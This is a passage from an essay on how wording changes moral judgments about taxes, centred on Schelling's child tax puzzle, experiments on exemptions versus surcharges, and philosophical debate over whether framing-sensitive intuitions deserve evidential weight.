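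Groups that voted on the rate chose an average of 56%, while groups that voted on the minimum chose amounts equivalent to a 92% tax. Other groups had a calculator that showed everyone's final income for any rate or minimum they tried. Their decisions were equivalent to taxes of 70% and 72%, which was not a statistically significant difference. With the calculator, groups voting on the rate chose a higher tax and groups voting on the minimum chose a lower one, so the calculator did not simply move one set of groups to the other's answer.

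Before the groups exchanged proposals, each student stated a preferred level of redistribution. Without the calculator, these levels were 48% for the tax rate and 86% for the minimum income. With it, they were 59% and 72%. Most of the remaining gap came from the first two of six rounds, so practice and bargaining seem to have helped too. The students had their own money at stake, and some of the agreement may have come from seeing more clearly what they would each gain. Because Schelling's question is about impartial judgment, a calculator for the four tax bills might help less there.

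### The norm that the wording brings to mind

McCaffery and Baron explain their results by supposing that people bring several norms to a tax question, such as "do no harm", "help children", "treat likes alike" and "expect the rich to pay more". Each is attractive, but they conflict in a complicated tax law. People then judge by whichever norm the wording makes most noticeable and neglect the others. A child bonus makes people think of helping children, and poor families need the help more, while a childless surcharge makes them think of who can afford to pay.

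On this account, people who care more about the gap between rich and poor should react more strongly to whichever sum the question names. The politicians' answers fit this reasonably well, since the wording mattered more the further left a politician's party stood. Based on Kuehnhanss and Heyndels' estimates, a member of Groen, the Flemish green party, would grant the rich couple about €290 less than the poor couple under the first wording and about €240 more under the second. For a member of the right-wing N-VA, the figures are about €180 less and €140 more, although the evidence for the party difference is weaker under the second wording.

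The account also explains why stating the other figures may not be enough. *Heuristics and Biases in Thinking about Tax* describes an experiment in which people set either a total tax or one of two taxes, with the other tax's rates shown on the screen. The total came to 17.35% of income when people set it directly and 21.87% when they set only one part. People who set one tax did not adjust fully for the other.

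Nobody measured which norm a participant had in mind, so the explanation rests on the pattern of answers, and a long enough list of norms could fit many patterns. Kahneman's simpler suggestion, that people favour the poor in whatever sum the question mentions, explains the child tax results about as well. It cannot explain the results of another experiment, in which McCaffery and Baron asked 100 people about tax plans for households that all had an income of $50,000.

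Under one plan, spouses filed separately, so marriage didn't affect anyone's tax. But a couple with one earner paid $12,600 and a couple with two equal earners paid $5,600, even though no household was richer than another. McCaffery and Baron showed all the same figures on screen in two arrangements that differed only in which comparison stood out. The first put married and unmarried households next to each other, and the second put one-earner and two-earner households next to each other. On a scale where 0 meant no better or worse than the other plans, the average fairness rating for separate filing was −0.14 in the first arrangement and −0.36 in the second.

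## How much weight to give a moral judgment that changes with the wording

Moral philosophers test principles against judgments about particular cases, roughly as scientists test theories against observations. If a principle implies that a surgeon may kill one healthy patient to provide organs for five others, most people's conviction that this would be wrong counts against the principle. John Rawls gave the best-known account of the method in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with judgments about cases, looks for principles that explain them, and revises whichever seems less credible when the two disagree. Rawls called the resulting fit between principles and judgments reflective equilibrium.

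Rawls set aside moral judgments that people make hesitantly, in fear or distress, or with something to gain. These criteria would not have excluded the answers of Schelling's students, who seem to have been calm and confident and were discussing a tax as though it didn't affect them. A philosopher who had asked them only one of the two questions would have taken the answer for good data. Sunstein and Kahneman (2007) point out in *Indignation*, an essay on moral intuition and law, that people who hear one version of the puzzle get no warning that they would have responded differently to another.

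### Three explanations of a reversal

How much weight the students' answers deserve depends on why they conflict. A student might have a settled view about the right child difference that one of the wordings distorts. Or she might hold two principles, such as helping families who struggle with the cost of a child and collecting more tax from people who can afford it, and each wording might bring a different one to mind. Or she might have had no view until someone asked, and made one up from whatever the question mentioned. These explanations lead to different predictions about what she would do next.

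| | After seeing both wordings | When choosing between sets of final tax bills | When asked again weeks later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted view | Drops one answer as a mistake | Chooses the same set whichever wording she saw first | Gives the same answer |
| Conflicting principles | Still feels drawn to both answers and can give a reason for each | Chooses a compromise that depends on how much each principle matters to her | Gives the same reasons, though the compromise may shift |
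| No prior view | Gives up either answer easily | Hesitates, or goes by details such as the layout | May well give a different answer |

The experiments so far don't show which of the three explanations is right. When Paetzel and colleagues gave voters a calculator, the voters' decisions about redistribution nearly converged, as one would expect if the wording had been distorting a settled view. The left-wing Flemish politicians who reacted most strongly to the wording look more like people with a strong principle that they applied to whichever sum the question mentioned. McCaffery and Baron's participants, who rated the same tax plan differently when only the layout of the figures changed, may have had no prior view of it. Different people may also reverse their judgments for different reasons.

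### Whether the students had a view at all

Kahneman favours the third explanation, and Sunstein and Kahneman argue for it at greater length. They write that neither of the students' intuitions survives once someone points out the inconsistency. The only description that avoids an arbitrary baseline is a complete table of after-tax incomes for every pre-tax income and number of children, and people have no clear moral intuitions about such a table when they look at it. On this account, strong moral intuitions respond to changes and differences, not to final states.

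Sunstein and Kahneman claim that the intuitions disappear, but they cite no experiment in which people looked at such a table. An earlier report about the outbreak problem by Kahneman and Tversky, in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, gives some reason to doubt the claim. People who saw that their own two answers conflicted were typically puzzled. After rereading the problems, they still wanted to give both answers, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky compare this to a perceptual illusion, which can persist after the viewer knows better. If the tax intuitions are like that, they may well persist after people see the conflict, but that wouldn't make them more likely to be right.

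A reversal also does not show by itself that people had no view for the wording to distort. Someone who thinks that a child should lower every household's tax by $2,000 might name a slightly larger or smaller amount for the rich depending on the wording, and that small shift is enough to produce a reversal. Kahneman's broader conclusion, that moral intuitions are about descriptions and not about substance, goes too far even if he is right about the child difference. The students' concern for the poor is about substance, since it stays the same when the wording changes. Their answers are therefore decent evidence that they wanted poor people to do better, but very weak evidence about how much a child should change anyone's tax.

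### How often the wording decides the answer

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses framing effects to argue against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral judgments are justified without support from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in steps. If people form intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions need independent support. Framing effects make intuitions unreliable, they occur in many circumstances, and people ought to know that they do. So intuitions formed in those circumstances may be true, but they need independent support to be justified.

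Demaree-Cotton accepts the standard but asks how often the wording decides the answer. Suppose 90% of people call an act right under one description and 20% under another. Then about 70 of every 100 people would have answered differently under the other description, and nobody should trust such a judgment. In experiments, the differences are usually much smaller. In one, 88% of participants judged it worse to deceive a friend than a stranger when they read about the stranger first, and 66% did when they read about the friend first, so the order made no difference to the answers of 78%. Across the significant effects in her survey of the literature, the share of people whose answers were unaffected ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged 80%. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks a belief is unjustified if its chance of error is as high as 45%. Demaree-Cotton suggests, without much confidence, that 80% is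 reliable enough for a judgment to count as justified until there is reason to doubt it.

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2021) object that her survey missed many studies. They also object that the difference between two groups does not measure how likely a given person's answer is to depend on the wording. If some people shift one way and others shift the opposite way, the shifts cancel out and the group difference understates how many people the wording affects. They pooled 109 articles with 49,564 participants, comparing descriptions that stressed good outcomes with descriptions that stressed bad ones. When separate groups saw the two descriptions, their average answers differed by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. The estimate fell to 0.22 standard deviations, a small effect, after a correction for studies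 that journals had probably never published. Most of the scenarios were versions of the outbreak problem, so the average is a poor guide to judgments about taxes. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested the same people with both descriptions and concluded that the case against some moral judgments had become stronger.

Judgments about the child tax change with the wording more often than moral judgments do on average. In McCaffery and Baron's experiment, 59% of participants took the same side under both wordings for one-earner couples, and 71% did for two-earner couples. LeBoeuf and Shafir's results imply that at most about 37.5% of Princeton students would have done so. That figure is far below any in Demaree-Cotton's survey, and too low to meet even the lenient standard in Sinnott-Armstrong's example, which allows a 45% chance of error. Demaree-Cotton's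 defence of moral intuitions in general can therefore succeed without supporting intuitions about the child tax.

Her method does give a reason to treat some answers differently. Of the 90 people who call the act right under the favourable description, 70 would have called it wrong under the unfavourable one. The 10 who call it wrong would probably have done so under either description. By the same reasoning, if nearly everyone else who hears a wording wants the rich to pay a higher surcharge than the poor, a student who wants equal surcharges is more likely than her classmates to have a settled view.

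Asking experts instead of students may not help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested professional philosophers on moral dilemmas and found that expertise on the specific issues did not seem to reduce the effects of wording or order.

### Harming, not aiding and the choice of a baseline

Some philosophers suspect that a hidden baseline also explains a much more important moral judgment. Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help them, even if the result is the same. Warren Quinn supported this view with two rescue cases. In the first, a rescuer can save either five people from drowning in one place or one person somewhere else. In the second, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. Most people approve of saving the five in the first case but not in the second.

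Tamara Horowitz's *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998) explains such judgments with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses relative to a reference point. The single swimmer is about to die anyway, so leaving him to drown looks like withholding a gain. The person on the road would otherwise live, so running him over looks like imposing a loss. People give losses more weight than gains of the same size. If this is the whole explanation, the rescue cases don't support a moral distinction between harming and not aiding.

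Kamm (1998), in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, discusses the same psychological work. On her view, as Colombo (2018) explains it in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, gains and losses describe outcomes, while harming and not aiding describe how someone brings about an outcome. In the outbreak problem, people die from the disease under both wordings. Every option is therefore a case of not aiding, yet people's choices change with the wording, so the two distinctions can't be the same. Kamm also argues that careful thought can show that one description of a case is better than another, and she discusses Schelling's tax case in support. Colombo is not convinced, because people still disagree about which description is right. In Colombo's view, Kamm also decides between descriptions with a definition of harming that she already accepts,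 which gives the intuitions a smaller role.

The child tax is a poor model for the rescue cases, though. Whether a driver runs someone over does not depend on how a witness describes it. But if all four tax bills stay the same, the legislature treats everyone the same whether it calls the child difference an exemption or a surcharge. The puzzle can therefore discredit a baseline in a tax table without discrediting the distinction between harming and not aiding.

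van Roojen (1999), in *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, replies to Horowitz that she misunderstands how people's reflection on their own first reactions contributes to moral thinking. Someone who learns that she reacts differently to the swimmer and the person on the road because one of them would otherwise live can ask herself whether that should matter. She may well decide that it should. It is much harder to imagine anyone deciding, on reflection, that a rich family's fair share of tax depends on whether the official table starts from no children or from two.

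### Competing reasons and after-tax incomes

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues in *Frame It Again* (2020) that it can be rational to respond differently to two descriptions even when you know they describe the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king who must sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon may prefer obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his fleet, and prefer failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, although obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Each description brings out a genuine reason, and he would overlook something important if he considered only one.

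The child tax partly fits this account. If "exemption" and "surcharge" bring different norms to mind, as McCaffery and Baron suppose, it isn't a mistake to care about both. However, Agamemnon still has to sail or stay at home, and a legislature has to set one tax for each household. Bermúdez's argument can justify feeling pulled in two directions, but not concluding both that the rich should have the larger child difference and that they should not. It suggests using the students' answers as a source of reasons to be weighed rather than as two verdicts.

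Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel think that questions like Schelling's concern the wrong thing, because no single tax provision is fair or unfair by itself. In *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), they argue that pre-tax income is not a natural baseline from which taxes subtract, because nobody could earn it without the property law, courts and markets that a government pays for with taxes. In their view, fairness depends on the whole pattern of what people have after taxes and transfers, together with the public services they receive. A $3,000 child difference for the rich might be fair in a country that provides poor families with free childcare and unfair in one that does not.

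Murphy and Nagel thus describe the problem much as Sunstein and Kahneman do, but they are less troubled by the lack of clear intuitions about it. They expect a theory of justice to provide most of the answer. This approach removes the arbitrary baseline, but it also makes the child tax question much harder to answer, because anyone judging one provision has to compare two entire tax systems, one with it and one without.

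### What to do with the two answers

The simplest response is to discard both answers. This is reasonable if the only question is whether the tax difference between households with and without children should be larger for the rich or the poor, but it can waste information. In Kuehnhanss and Heyndels's survey, changing the wording shifted Flemish politicians' average answers much more for the poorest and richest couples than for the couple in the middle. Their answers are therefore better evidence about the size of a typical child benefit than about how it should vary with income.

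Averaging the two wordings, which looks like a fair compromise, turns two steep and opposite schedules into an almost flat benefit. Kuehnhanss and Heyndels do not calculate these averages, but they follow from their figures. The poorer couple received €330 under one wording and €178 under the other, an average of €254. The richer couple received €132 and €368, an average of €250.

This result depends on giving the wordings equal weight. Let *w* be the weight on the question about how much *more* a couple with a child should receive. The poorer couple then gets 178 + 152*w* euros and the richer couple gets 368 − 236*w*. The two amounts are equal when *w* is about 0.49, so equal weighting is very close to the point where the preference switches from one couple to the other. With a weight of two thirds, the poorer couple gets €279 and the richer one €211. With a weight of one third, they get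 €229 and €289.

Equal weights would make sense if the two wordings pushed people equally far in opposite directions from what they really think, but nobody has shown this. If only one wording distorts a settled view, that wording should get no weight. If the politicians hold two conflicting principles, the weights should depend on how important each principle is, and equal weights would be a coincidence. If the politicians had no view, the average reflects only how the questions were worded. The choice of wordings is also arbitrary, since adding a third, such as a question about percentages of income, could change the average.

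Another option is to show people both wordings. Kahneman and Tversky recommend deliberately framing a problem in more than one way, which is a good way to find out whether a judgment is fragile but a less dependable way to fix it. Sunstein and Kahneman describe a study of compensation for a man whom a robber shot in a shop. The median award was $100,000 higher if the man was there only because his usual shop was closed. When people saw both stories, 90% said that the awards should not differ. In a study of personal injuries, participants who imagined the victim agreeing to the injury in advance set compensation about twice as high as those who imagined him choosing between money and a cure. Participants also saw the other group's instructions, but they thought both sets were fair and did not notice that the two sets were likely to lead to different awards.

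Comparing cases side by side can also change judgments in ways that are not obviously improvements, so anyone who prefers the side-by-side judgment has to argue for it. In the experiments in *Moral preference reversals*, participants judged cases of killing one person to save others. When they rated the cases separately, they thought it worse to kill someone directly to save many people than to kill someone indirectly to save a few. When they rated the cases together, the order reversed.

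For the child tax, the most promising question is about the four final bills, or the incomes they leave. If one option took less from the poor overall, people could choose it for that reason without having any view about children, so the options below all take the same total from the poor. They assume equal numbers of each kind of couple, with incomes of $25,000 and $100,000 as before.

| Child difference | Poor, with children | Poor, childless | Rich, with children | Rich, childless |
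| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 for the poor, $3,000 for the rich | $22,000 | $21,000 | $70,000 | $67,000 |
| $2,000 for both | $22,500 | $20,500 | $69,500 | $67,500 |
| $3,000 for the poor, $1,000 for the rich | $23,000 | $20,000 | $69,000 | $68,000 |

In every row, the two poor couples together pay $7,000 in tax and the two rich couples pay $63,000. "Favour the poor" no longer settles the choice between rows, because any extra money for poor parents comes from poor couples without children. Anyone choosing has to decide how much a child should change a couple's tax at each income.

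Sunstein and Kahneman would expect people to have no clear intuition about this table, and they may be right, but people can make consistent judgments about some fairly complicated tax comparisons. Tuxhorn, Farrar and Matthaei (2025) asked 1,264 Canadian adults which of two hypothetical tax profiles, which varied in tax rates and benefits, was fairer. The respondents strongly preferred progressive taxation, and they also disliked large differences in the rates that people with equal earnings paid. The German employees in Traub's study, who stated whole tax bills, did not show the reversal that Schelling's hypothesis predicts. If people looking at the table hesitated or chose at random, that would support Kahneman's view that they had no opinion to begin with.

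The last resort is to rely on a principle. Some evidence suggests that judgments about which considerations matter are steadier than judgments about what to do. Dabbagh's *Intuitions about moral relevance* discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's views about which features of a situation matter morally. But people can agree that need and the cost of a child are both relevant without agreeing on how to weigh them. Different principles also lead to different taxes. Taxing families by their ability to pay can justify a larger reduction for rich parents, while a principle of equal public support for every child leads to equal sums. Anyone defending either principle needs evidence from judgments that stay the same when the question is reworded, and can't cite one of the students' answers while ignoring the other.
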